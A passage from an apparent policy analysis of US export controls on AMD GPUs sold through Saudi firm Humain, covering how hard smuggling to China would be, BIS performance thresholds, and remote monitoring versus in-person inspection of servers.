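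How much harm a smuggled GPU could do also depends on the model. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB a second, giving the MI325X as an example. In November, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the United States had approved the sale of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. If Chinese companies can buy an MI325X legally, they have less reason to smuggle one from Jeddah. But legal buyers must accept security checks, and China's total purchases of a chip cannot exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers, so smuggling could still be worthwhile. The MI355X is well above the performance limit. On these grounds, Humain could more easily justify putting MI325X or MI350P GPUs in its boxes than MI355X ones.

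Remote monitoring could replace many inspections. A server could regularly report its location and the serial numbers of its GPUs, and Humain could investigate when one stopped reporting. But this would not work for customers who want to keep the machine off the internet, such as a remote oil site or a bank with very sensitive data. Saudi Arabia's rules on critical systems would also stop AMD or a US official from logging in from abroad. Humain's Saudi staff could inspect those machines in person and send the results to BIS, but BIS would then have to rely on the company that sold the machines.
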